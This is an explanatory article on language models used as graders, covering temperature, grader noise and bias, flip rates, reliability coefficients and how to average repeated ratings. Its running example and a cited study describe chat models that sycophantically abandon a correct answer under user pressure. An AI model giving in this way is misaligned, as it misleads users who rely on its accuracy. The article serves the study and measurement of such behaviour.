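# Language models as graders: averaging ratings, voting on yes/no verdicts and choosing a temperature

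## What is a language-model grader, and why does it change its mind?

A language-model grader is an instruction-tuned language model (one trained to follow written requests) that researchers prompt to assess the output of another model, called the model under test. Many papers call the grader a "judge". Researchers use graders when there is no answer key. A program can check the answer to a sum, but it cannot check whether a summary is coherent or whether an assistant gave in to a user who was wrong. People can check these things, but they are slow and expensive. Each call to the grader produces a verdict, and two calls on the same output may produce different verdicts.

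The practice took shape in 2023. Until then, researchers mostly scored generated text by counting the words and phrases it shared with a human-written reference, and on open-ended tasks those counts tracked human opinion poorly. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate news summaries and combined the probabilities of the possible ratings into one score. GPT-4's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.19 for ROUGE-1, a standard count of shared words. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the approach its usual name and published MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons, and the experts agreed with one another in 81%. These figures don't measure how often a second call to GPT-4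 would have returned the same verdict.

### What the grader receives and returns

Each call sends the grader one prompt, which holds instructions, a rubric defining the quality in question, the output to assess and usually the input that produced it. The G-Eval prompt for summaries contains, in order, a short description of the task, a definition of coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, three evaluation steps drafted by a language model, the news article, the summary, and a blank form with room for only the score. The grader fills in a digit. A program then extracts the verdict from the completion. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) took the last integer in the text and retried the call if the completion did not end in a whole number from 1 to 10.

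Suppose a team has fine-tuned a chat model (trained it further) on customer-service transcripts and now suspects that it gives in too readily to users who are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The team writes a set of prompts in which a user contradicts a correct answer. In one, the model has said that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the user insists that it is Sydney. The team asks the grader to rate how firmly each reply holds to the correct answer, from 1 (abandons it) to 10 (holds to it without concession). It also asks for a yes/no verdict on whether the reply gave in.

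The number is a rating, and the yes or no is a boolean verdict. G-Eval also had a boolean prompt, which contained an article, a summary and the question "Does the summary contain factual inconsistency?" The team could also ask for a pairwise choice by showing the grader a reply from the fine-tuned model and one from the original model and asking which holds more firmly, with a tie allowed. Zheng and colleagues compared the formats. Pairwise choices require much more grading as models are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ratings of single answers scale better but may miss small differences, and they may shift more than pairwise choices when researchers switch graders.

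Real tests of sycophancy look much like the team's. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had one language model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns while a grader scored every reply from 4 (holds the correct position and rejects the false premise) down to 0 (asserts the premise as its own view). The grader also gave a yes/no flag for collapse. In one run the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The model under test, DeepSeek V4 Pro, still fully held to the correct explanation on turn 9 but collapsed on turn 12. In SPINE, a reply counts as collapsed exactly when it scores 0. The team with the customer-service model asks its two questions separately, so one reply can receive a 5 and a "yes".

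### Next-token probabilities and temperature

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a number. At each step it computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The software turns the logits into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that the caller chooses. Suppose that the reply about Australia sympathises with the user at length and only then names Canberra, that the grader must answer with a bare number, and that only three ratings have any real chance. With invented logits, the formula gives these probabilities:

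| Rating | Logit | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 9% | 18% | 25% |
| 6 | 2.0 | 63% | 49% | 41% |
| 7 | 1.6 | 28% | 33% | 34% |

At $T = 1$, about half of all calls return a 6, a third return a 7, and the rest return a 5. Raising the temperature flattens this distribution and lowering it sharpens it, but 6 remains the most likely rating and 5 the least likely. Temperature rescales the logits without changing their order, as Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) point out for verdicts in general in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The chance $p$ that a yes/no verdict is "yes" depends only on the temperature and the gap between the two logits. If the logit for "yes" is 1 higher than the logit for "no", $p$ is 73% at $T = 1$ and 88% at $T = 0.5$.

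A grader seems to change its mind because each call starts from the same prompt, with no record of earlier calls, and makes a fresh draw. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines a grader call as a random mapping from the question, the responses, the prompt template and the settings to a verdict. The distribution stays the same from call to call, and its mean is the expected rating. In the table's middle column, the expected rating is about 6.15, which no single call can return.

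At $T = 0$ the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Repeated calls through a commercial service often still differ, even though greedy decoding should make them match exactly. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found this for graders from the Gemini and Claude families. Yagubyan lists the likely causes as the way a provider batches requests, reduced numerical precision, and floating-point rounding. Each can change a logit very slightly, which is enough to swap the order of two tokens that are almost tied.

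### Explanations before the verdict

Many prompts ask the grader to explain its assessment before it gives the verdict, a technique known as chain of thought. The grader samples the explanation token by token like any other text, and the probabilities for the verdict then depend on what it has just written. If $e$ stands for an explanation and $v$ for a verdict, then

$$P(v) = \sum_e P(e)\,P(v \mid e)$$

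and chance enters twice. For the hedged reply about Canberra, one explanation may dwell on the sympathetic opening and lead to a 4 or a 5. Another may dwell on the closing sentence, where the correct answer stands, and lead to a 7 or an 8. If the two kinds of explanation are equally common, with mean ratings of 4.5 and 7.5, the choice of explanation alone contributes a standard deviation of 1.5 points, before the grader has drawn the rating itself.

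Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, report a result that seems to contradict this, but it leaves out the variation between one explanation and the next. They read the rating probabilities directly from the model and found them narrower after an explanation. When GPT-4o rated single responses from the benchmark RewardBench, the standard deviation, with the scale shrunk to run from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. They generated each explanation by greedy decoding, so the smaller figure is the spread that remains once the explanation is fixed.

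Li and colleagues captured both by running each grading prompt ten times with different random seeds and measuring how often consecutive runs returned the same verdict. At $T = 1$, verdicts given with explanations were less repeatable than those given without them in all twelve combinations of two graders, three grading formats and two datasets. When Gemma 3 27B rated single answers to MT-Bench questions, for instance, consistency was 0.87 without explanations and 0.82 with them. Some of the drop for the other grader, a Qwen model, may come from garbled, unparseable completions, which were more common when it wrote explanations. Gemma had no such errors at that temperature, so the explanations themselves are the likelier cause of its drop.

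Explanations can still be useful. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) told graders to skip the explanation and found that many became less consistent. Qwen3-30B got much worse on hard comparisons, while a few of the strongest models held steady or improved slightly. An explanation adds a random step, but it may also keep a weaker grader's verdict sensible.

The order of the verdict and the reasoning also matters. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the grader is told to decide whether a reply accepts the user's premise, rejects it or does neither, and to return a small data record with the answer in the first field and one line of reasoning in the next. If the grader fills in the fields in that order, the reasoning cannot affect the verdict because the verdict is already written. By contrast, models that reason at length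 by default can add the extra random step even when they are told to give only a number. Lail and Markham switched off such reasoning in their experiments to isolate the effects of prompts and averaging.

### Noise and bias

Suppose the team grades three replies to the Australia prompt five times each, with an explanation before every rating, and also asks human experts for a rating to treat as correct. The numbers are invented.

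| Reply | Five ratings | Mean | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: states flatly that the capital is Canberra | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10.0 | 10 |
| B: sympathises at length, then names Canberra | 4, 7, 5, 8, 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| C: gives three learned paragraphs on Canberra, then agrees that the capital is Sydney | 7, 7, 8, 7, 7 | 7.2 | 2 |

Reply B shows grader noise, the variation between verdicts when the same grader receives the same prompt and output again. A team that called the grader once might have recorded a 4 or an 8. The average of five calls matches the experts' figure here, partly by luck, and an average of fifty would vary less.

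Reply C shows grader bias, the error that would remain in the average of unlimited repeated verdicts. Its ratings barely vary between calls but are about five points too high, so averaging more of them would not correct the error. Perhaps the reply's length and display of knowledge affect the ratings more than its last sentence does.

Yes/no verdicts behave the same way. If the grader answers "yes, it gave in" for reply B on two calls out of five, the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, is 40%. If it answers "no" for reply C on all five, the flip rate is zero even though every verdict is wrong. When Zheng and colleagues added worked examples to GPT-4's prompt, the share of pairwise choices that stayed the same after the two answers swapped places rose from 65% to 77.5%, but they warned that high consistency may not mean high accuracy.

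Their swap test also shows that whether a preference counts as noise or bias depends on what the repeated calls hold fixed. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of their test cases. Repeated calls with the answers in the same order reproduce that preference every time, so it counts as bias. Shuffling the order before each call turns it into variation that averaging can reduce.

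### The metric as an average

The team does not much care about any single reply. It wants one number for the fine-tuned model, and that number, the metric, is an average of averages. With $N$ prompts, $M$ responses to each prompt and $k$ verdicts on each response, it is

$$\frac{1}{NMk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{l=1}^{k} v_{ijl}$$

where $v_{ijl}$ is the $l$-th verdict on the $j$-th response to prompt $i$. For the boolean question the team counts "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and the metric becomes the share of verdicts that say the model gave in. With 200 prompts, 4 responses to each and 5 verdicts on each response, the team averages 4,000 verdicts.

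Chance enters this average at three levels. The first is the choice of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population, because researchers usually want to measure the underlying skill, not just performance on those questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the resulting uncertainty data noise and gives a simple example. If a model always gives the same answer when a question is repeated, and it gets half of the questions in the population right, its score on 100 randomly drawn questions still has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

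Like the grader, the model under test samples its output, so it may give in on one reply to the Australia prompt and hold firm on the next. Wang calls this prediction noise. Grader noise adds to it, and researchers can separate the two only by grading the same response more than once. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three responses to each prompt and graded each response three times.

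More data at the right level shrinks each of these random parts, but more prompts and responses do not reduce a grader's bias. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) models each score as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the prompt, an effect of the particular response, a constant offset for the grader, and a random remainder. The offset is the grader's bias, and only a change in the set of graders can reduce it in the average. Zhu and colleagues measured each offset against the mean of a panel of five graders, so the offsets do not include any error that all five shared.

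The formula also leaves out variation between training runs. If the team had fine-tuned the model with the same recipe but another random seed, the result would have been a somewhat different model, and the team can't tell from the 4,000 verdicts how different.

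## How much do repeated verdicts differ?

Grader noise is the easiest source of randomness in the team's average to measure on its own. Published figures range from almost no variation between repeated verdicts to nearly as much as a coin toss, partly because studies use different measures and grade different things.

### Three measures of scatter

The flip rate suits yes/no verdicts and pairwise choices. If the most common verdict on an item appears $n_{\max}$ times in $k$ calls, then

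$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{n_{\max}}{k}$$

The flip rate cannot exceed 50% with two possible verdicts, but it can reach 67% if the grader may also declare a tie. Two fresh calls disagree more often than one might expect from the flip rate. At reply B's flip rate of 40%, they disagree with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%.

For ratings, the simplest measure is the within-item standard deviation. For reply B's five ratings (4, 7, 5, 8 and 6), the squared deviations from the mean add up to 10. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of ratings, gives a variance of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The standard deviation is zero for reply A and 0.4 for reply C.

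The intraclass correlation compares this noise with the differences between items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The within-item variance averages 0.9 across the three replies. The variance of their mean ratings is 4.2. Subtracting the roughly 0.2 that comes from noise in the means leaves 4.0. The intraclass correlation is therefore 4.0 / (4.0 + 0.9), or 0.82, so about four-fifths of the variance in single ratings comes from differences between replies and the rest is noise.

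This makes the coefficient depend on the items as much as on the grader. If the team had picked three replies with expected ratings of 5.5, 6 and 6.5, the variance between them would have been 0.25, and the same noise would have given an intraclass correlation of 0.22. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a grader that errs on 4.72% of checklist items and changed only how much the graded answers differed in quality. KR-20, a related coefficient for yes/no checklists, moved from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the items next to any such coefficient.

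### Agreement when one label dominates

Many papers instead report raw agreement, the share of items on which two runs give the same verdict. Raw agreement can be high even when the grader is useless. Suppose the customer-service model rarely gives in, and a grader ignores the replies and answers "yes" at random 5% of the time. Two runs will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the replies. This grader's flip rate is also misleadingly low, at about 5% on every reply.

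Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, gives the standard correction, Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement between the two runs, and $p_e$ is the share of items on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each run uses each label. The useless grader has a kappa of 0. A grader that also says "yes" 5% of the time, but whose two runs agree on 96% of replies, has a kappa of 0.58.

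Kappa is also uninformative unless the labels vary. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give an example from RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which people preferred one of the two. The standard loading script puts the preferred response first in every pair, so the correct answer is always "A". A grader that always chose the first response would match every label, yet kappa is 0 for every grader, good or bad. After they shuffled the order, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

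### Fifty verdicts on every question

Yagubyan made the most detailed measurement of grader noise, using 29 questions in ten categories, including writing, coding, mathematics and ethics. Each question had one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared every pair of responses 50 times at $T = 1$ and could declare a tie. Each grader also rated every response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The experiment took 8,700 calls in total.

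| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Questions above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Questions with no flips | 11 of 29 | 14 of 29 |
| Intraclass correlation of ratings | 0.58 | 0.77 |

(The counts of questions with no flips come from the paper's question-by-question tables. Its summary gives 8 and 10, which do not match them.)

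Few questions have a flip rate near the mean over both graders, 13.6%. For each grader, the eight questions above 20% produced about three-quarters of the minority verdicts, while a third or more of the questions produced none. The question-by-question flip rates imply that two single runs would disagree on at least 18% of the questions. Yagubyan infers from the mean that about one verdict in seven would change on a second run, which is too low because either run can give the minority verdict.

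Flip rates were low for both graders on factual knowledge and role-play, and higher on coding, writing and reasoning. But the two graders were mostly inconsistent on different questions. Only two of the 29 questions had flip rates above 20% for both. On one mathematics question, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts split 27 to 23, while GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times. Whether a question is borderline therefore seems to depend partly on the grader.

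Repeated ratings of the same item had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single rating has a margin of roughly 1.2 points either side. The mean ratings of the two competing responses differed by only 0.19 points with one grader and 0.36 with the other. Single ratings of 8 for one response and 9 for the other are therefore weak evidence that the second is better.

Yagubyan also attributes 44.7% of the variance in ratings to noise. This is probably too high, because the intraclass correlations imply noise shares of 42% for one grader and 23% for the other, and a pooled figure should fall between them. The pooled calculation may have counted differences between the graders, or between the two responses to a question, as noise. If so, the 0.6-point figure from the same calculation is also somewhat too high.

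To test how many votes are needed to settle on a verdict, Yagubyan drew random samples of different sizes from the 50 verdicts, 500 times per size, and measured how often the sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single vote matched 86.6% of the time, as expected from a mean flip rate of 13.6%. With twenty votes, the match rate reached 97%.

| Votes needed to match the 50-trial majority | 90% of the time | 95% of the time |
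|---|---|---|
| All questions | 3 | 11 |
| Easy questions (mean flip rate below 10%) | 1 | 3 |
| Hard questions (10% or above) | 15 | more than 50 |

The averages in the first row combine 14 easy questions with 15 hard ones. The easy questions had a mean flip rate of 2.9%, so one vote was nearly always enough. The hard ones averaged 23.6%, and extra votes barely help on some of them. On a question that splits 54 to 46, a single vote matches the more common verdict 54% of the time, the majority of three votes matches it 56% of the time, and the majority of eleven about 61%. Yagubyan sorted the questions by the same flip rates that determine how many votes they need, so a researcher can't use the table to predict which questions will be hard.

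### Close pairs and shuffled order

Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched responses as a stress test. The two sets had mean ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Close pairs raise the flip rate, and a set of items that all deserve about a 9 also lowers the intraclass correlation, because the items differ so little. If the standard deviation between items were 2 points and the noise were still 0.6 points, the coefficient would be 0.92.

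Exam marking is at the other extreme. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash mark students' mathematics scripts repeatedly and found an intraclass correlation of 0.99. Human marks on the geometry paper had ranged from 0 to 37.5 out of 40, so the differences between scripts were far larger than any noise in the marking. The method probably helped too, because the model only decided whether a script met each item on a checklist, and a program added up the points.

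Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two responses from call to call, so a grader's preference for one position also produces flips. A deterministic grader that always chose the first response would have a flip rate near 50%. The published results do not separate the two orders, so the 13.6% includes both grader noise and order effects. At $T = 0$, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was only 2.8%. If the order was still shuffled in that run, position alone decided few of its verdicts.

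The vote counts also depend on using the majority of 50 calls as the reference verdict. That majority is stable for most questions, but it may not be correct, and no human expert judged these pairs. For the closest questions, it may not even be stable. Yagubyan calculates that a response needs 33 of the 50 votes before its lead is distinguishable from an even split at the usual 5% level. In 11 of the 58 combinations of grader and question, the most common verdict had fewer than 33 votes, and another 50 calls might well have produced a different winner.

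With only 29 questions, the mean flip rate is itself uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-4o-mini runs from 7.7% to 19.4%. Both graders also came from OpenAI and are now old. Norman and colleagues ran 17 graders, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, three to five times each at $T = 0$. On average, single verdicts matched the majority 97% of the time on MT-Bench comparisons and 95% of the time on the harder JudgeBench, which corresponds to flip rates of about 3% and 5%. (What they call the "flip rate" is something else, the share of verdicts that change when the two responses swap places.)

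These lower figures don't establish that newer graders are more consistent, because the temperature was different as well. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna accepts only $T = 1$, and when Rao and Callison-Burch repeated 82 of its verdicts in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), 71 (87%) were the same. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), even the most consistent grader gave the same judgement on all three runs for only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases.

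### Noise gathers in borderline items

The uneven pattern in Yagubyan's data also appears with other graders and other kinds of material. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) took real questions from a company chatbot that looks up internal documents, and had five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score the chatbot's answers. Each model scored relevance, accuracy and completeness from 0 to 1, ten times at each of two temperatures. The standard deviation was low on average but much higher for many individual questions. At $T = 1$, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a few answers an accuracy of 0 on some runs and 1 on others, but scored most of the rest consistently.

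The prompt may have caused some of these jumps. It told the grader to give 0 on every criterion to an answer that amounted to "I don't know". If an answer supplied some information and then admitted a gap, the grader might apply that rule in one run and not in another, and the score would jump across the whole scale. Completeness varied most overall, perhaps because the grader has to decide how much a full answer should contain. Lau's evidence is hard to check further because the questions are private and most of the results appear only in charts. There are also no human scores to compare with.

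The exam scripts provide a cleaner test because they have a fixed pass mark. Schaus and Ronval found that 412 of 435 scripts either passed all four runs or failed all four. The other 23 had an average mark of 19.88, against a pass mark of 20. The grader's marks moved by only about half a point from run to run, but that was enough to change the result for students near the pass mark.

Rao and Callison-Burch saw the same thing in the probabilities. They tested Jev, a classifier-like model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, so it is not a grader in the usual sense. Over five passes through a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of its yes/no verdicts changed at least once, all on items whose average probability of "yes" was between 0.4 and 0.6.

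An earlier study suggests the same, though its numbers are harder to interpret. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) asked three small open models to pick the best of five responses to each of 55 questions, 100 times per question. They summarised the results with McDonald's omega, a coefficient from psychological testing that estimates how much of the variation in a set of scores reflects a common underlying value. Above $T = 0$, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. By the usual rule of thumb, values below 0.7 are questionable.

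Omega was lower on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, than on the much harder BIG-Bench Hard, for all three graders at every temperature above zero. On most of the SQuAD questions all five responses were correct, so the grader had little basis for choosing between them. When the same graders only had to mark answers as correct or incorrect, with the right answer in the prompt, omega rose to 0.99. These values are not comparable with Yagubyan's intraclass correlations, because omega, as the study defines it, describes the combined result of all 100 repeats, while the intraclass correlation describes a single rating. Omega is also designed for numerical scores, whereas the letters A to E have no natural order.

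### Averages move less than single verdicts

Yagubyan estimates that a 100-question benchmark graded once will contain about 14 verdicts that differ from the majority, and argues that this is enough to threaten rankings of models up to ten points apart. The total is steadier than that suggests. Some of the 14 verdicts favour one model and some favour the other, so they partly cancel. If calls are independent and $f_i$ is the flip rate on question $i$, then, leaving ties aside, the share of wins over $N$ questions has a standard deviation of

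$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(1-f_i)}$$

In Yagubyan's data, $f_i(1-f_i)$ averages about 0.09 for both graders, so the standard deviation on 100 such questions is about 3 percentage points. Grader noise alone would rarely reverse a ten-point gap but could easily reverse a gap of two or three points. The customer-service team's metric, based on one yes/no verdict for each of 200 equally difficult replies, would move by about 2 points between gradings.

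Measurements on a real benchmark agree with this arithmetic. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on tasks from German public administration, such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. To check their grader, GPT-4o mini, they scored 200 items per task ten times at $T = 0$ with a fixed random seed. Scores for a single item still varied, with an average standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% intervals for the mean score were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, depending on the metric.

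Noise of that size, if independent from item to item, would partly cancel over 200 items and give a single run an interval about 0.012 to 0.015 wide, which is close to the measured widths. These widths are small compared with the differences between good and bad models, but not compared with the differences between neighbours in the ranking. On summarisation, the 39 models' scores ran from 0.46 to 0.78, so the average gap between neighbours was less than 0.01. Dalerci and colleagues therefore recommend reading the rankings as broad tiers.

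## How should repeated ratings be averaged?

Noise in the ratings mostly cancels in an average over 200 replies, but it can still distort the rating of any one reply. To compare how firmly two replies hold to the correct answer, or to find and read the ten worst replies, the customer-service team needs a stable rating for each reply. The simplest way to get one is to call the grader several times on each reply and take the mean.

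### The error in a mean of k ratings

Suppose that $k$ independent calls give one reply the ratings $v_1, \dots, v_k$. Each rating is a draw from the same distribution, whose mean is the expected rating and whose standard deviation is $\sigma$. The average of the draws, $\bar v$, is centred on the expected rating too, but it varies less. The variances of independent draws add up, and dividing the sum by $k$ divides its variance by $k^2$:

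$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar v) = \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{l=1}^{k}\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the average and the expected rating. The table shows the standard error for two levels of noise, the 0.6 points that Yagubyan measured and the 1.6 points in reply B's five ratings.

| Ratings averaged | $\sigma = 0.6$ | $\sigma = 1.6$ |
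|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

With the smaller noise, two extra calls cut the error from 0.60 to 0.35, and five more cut it only to 0.21. To reach a target standard error $e$, a team needs

$$k \ge \left(\frac{\sigma}{e}\right)^2$$

ratings. If the team prefers to set a 95% margin $m$, which is 1.96 standard errors, it needs $(1.96\,\sigma/m)^2$. A margin of half a point takes 6 ratings when $\sigma$ is 0.6 and 40 when it is 1.6. Halving the margin quadruples the number of calls.

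Comparing two responses takes more calls because both averages are noisy. With $k$ ratings of each response, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$, so a gap of $d$ points equals two standard errors when $k = 8\sigma^2/d^2$. At $\sigma = 0.6$, the gaps of 0.36 and 0.19 points between Yagubyan's responses require 23 and 80 ratings of each response.

The team has to estimate $\sigma$ from a pilot. Three ratings of one reply give a poor estimate, but three ratings of each of 50 replies give a usable average variance. Because the noise is concentrated in borderline replies, that average will be too high for most replies and too low for a few. The calls must also be independent. If the service returns a stored answer, or a fixed random seed reproduces the same text, eight ratings provide no more information than one.

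Measured gains from averaging more ratings shrink much as the formula predicts. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) scores a model's safety in each scenario from 0 to 100 and compares averages of one to nine runs with the average of ten. Most of the improvement came within the first five runs, and the ten-run score was stable to within about a point. The comparison makes the larger subsets look more accurate than they are, because their runs also make up most of the ten-run average.

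More calls bring the average closer to the grader's expected rating, not to human opinion. If the expected ratings correlate with human ratings at $\rho$, and the noise is unrelated to human opinion, then the average of $k$ ratings correlates with human ratings at

$$r_k = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}}}$$

where ICC is the intraclass correlation of single ratings. For GPT-4o-mini in Yagubyan's data, with an ICC of 0.58, one rating reaches 76% of $\rho$, three reach 90%, and eight reach 96%. A grader with an ICC of 0.92 reaches 96% on its first call, so repetition has almost nothing to add.

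This may explain a result in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026). Ratings from a GPT-5 grader correlated with the average opinion of human participants about as well as the mean of two participants did. Averaging several GPT-5 ratings improved the correlation only modestly, while adding more people to the panel improved it substantially. Repeated calls share the grader's bias, whereas errors vary from person to person.

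### Weighting each rating by its probability

Sampling is a roundabout way to learn a distribution that the model has already computed. In G-Eval, Liu and colleagues instead multiplied each permitted rating $s_i$ by the probability of its token and added up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

The reply about Australia had probabilities at $T = 1$ of 18%, 49% and 33% for ratings of 5, 6 and 7, so its expected rating is 6.15. A single call gives this value directly, with no sampling error.

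Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid two problems with single ratings. One digit, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, often dominated, so the ratings barely separated good summaries from bad ones. The models also returned whole numbers even when the prompt requested decimals, which produced many ties. The API for GPT-3.5 returned token probabilities, but the API for GPT-4 did not at the time, so for GPT-4 they sampled 20 ratings per summary at $T = 1$ and used the frequencies to estimate the probabilities. This is the same as taking the mean of the 20 ratings, which has a standard error of $0.22\,\sigma$.

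The weighting raised GPT-3.5's average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401, but GPT-4's only from 0.502 to 0.514. On Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, GPT-4 fell from 0.446 to 0.418 with the weighting. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, which their version of tau counts as neither right nor wrong. A score that leaves close summaries tied therefore can't put them in the wrong order.

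Probability weighting works when the verdict is the first token of the reply, or when only fixed wording comes before it. In the largest trial, reported in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate 96,800 journal articles on the four-point scale of the UK's national research assessment, from the title and abstract alone. They requested only a rating and limited replies to five tokens.

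Even so, the first token was often not the rating. When the reply was "Score: 3*", the digit came fourth. A program had to find that position, read the alternatives there, discard any that were not ratings and rescale the rest to add up to 1. In one example the probabilities were 0.9968 for a 3, 0.0032 for a 2 and 0.00005 for a 4, which gives a score of 2.997. OpenAI's service returned only the five likeliest tokens at each position, so any rating outside the five counted as impossible. (A scale that runs to 10 needs extra care, because some models write 10 as two tokens, and the probability of "1" then covers both ratings.)

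The assessors' ratings of individual articles no longer exist, so Thelwall and Yang compared the scores with the average rating of the department that submitted each article. Probability-weighted scores had the highest correlation in 24 of 34 subject areas, which held 98% of the articles. The weighted scores slightly outperformed averages of ordinary ratings from a prompt that let the model discuss the article first, and they cost less because the replies were short. Without weighting, the most likely rating from the short prompt did worse than the ordinary ratings, so the improvement came from the weighting rather than the shorter prompt.

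Token probabilities can change between identical calls. For one article, the probability of a 3 was 82% on two calls and 92% on two others, so the weighted score moved between 3.18 and 3.08 even though the reply text was the same each time. Thelwall and Yang recommend averaging five weighted scores. They also asked the model to state the percentages in its reply, but this failed. More than half of the replies gave the same list (10%, 20%, 40% and 30% for ratings of 1 to 4), although more than 90% of the model's actual ratings for such articles were 3s.

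### Why one explanation is not enough

If the grader writes an explanation before the rating, the token probabilities describe only what it would do after that particular explanation. The variance of a rating $v$ splits into a part within explanations $e$ and a part between them:

$$\operatorname{Var}(v) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\operatorname{Var}(v \mid e)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_e\big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid e]\big)$$

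Reading the probabilities removes the variance within explanations but leaves the variance between them. For the hedged reply about Canberra, half of the explanations lead to a 4 or a 5 and the other half to a 7 or an 8, with all four ratings equally likely. The variance is 0.25 within explanations and 2.25 between them. One probability-weighted call returns either 4.5 or 7.5, although the expected rating is 6. Over eight calls, weighting reduces the standard error only from 0.56 to 0.53, so almost all of the reduction in error from repeated calls has to come from writing new explanations.

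Tong, He and colleagues (2025), in *G-VEval*, derive the same result for a GPT-4o grader that explains its rating of an image caption. One explanation is enough if the mean rating barely changes from one explanation to the next, and they measured the variance of that mean at 0.0144 on a scale from 0 to 100. If that figure is in raw points, the standard deviation is 0.12 points out of 100, which is negligible. If they first rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, it is equivalent to 12 points out of 100, which is too large to ignore. Captions may also leave less room for interpretation than long conversations do. A team can check its own case by generating ten explanations for each of a few replies and comparing the weighted scores.

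### Mean, median or most common rating

A team with several ratings could also report their median or the most common value. Wang and colleagues compared these options with the mean, using the grader's probabilities instead of sampled ratings, so the results contain no sampling error. They used GPT-4o and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each grader saw pairs in which people had preferred one response, and it earned one point for giving that response the higher score and half a point for a tie. The mean was more accurate than the most probable rating, which is what greedy decoding returns, in 92 of 120 cases. The cases combine four graders, three grading formats, prompts with and without explanations, and five sets of pairs. Because they share graders and data, they are not independent tests.

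GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B had these accuracies when they rated one response at a time, without explanations, on a scale from 1 to 9:

| | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable rating | 84.0% | 80.5% | 72.2% | 71.9% |
| Median | 84.6% | 80.2% | 73.6% | 73.9% |
| Mean, rounded | 85.2% | 80.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
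| Mean | 88.0% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 81.5% |

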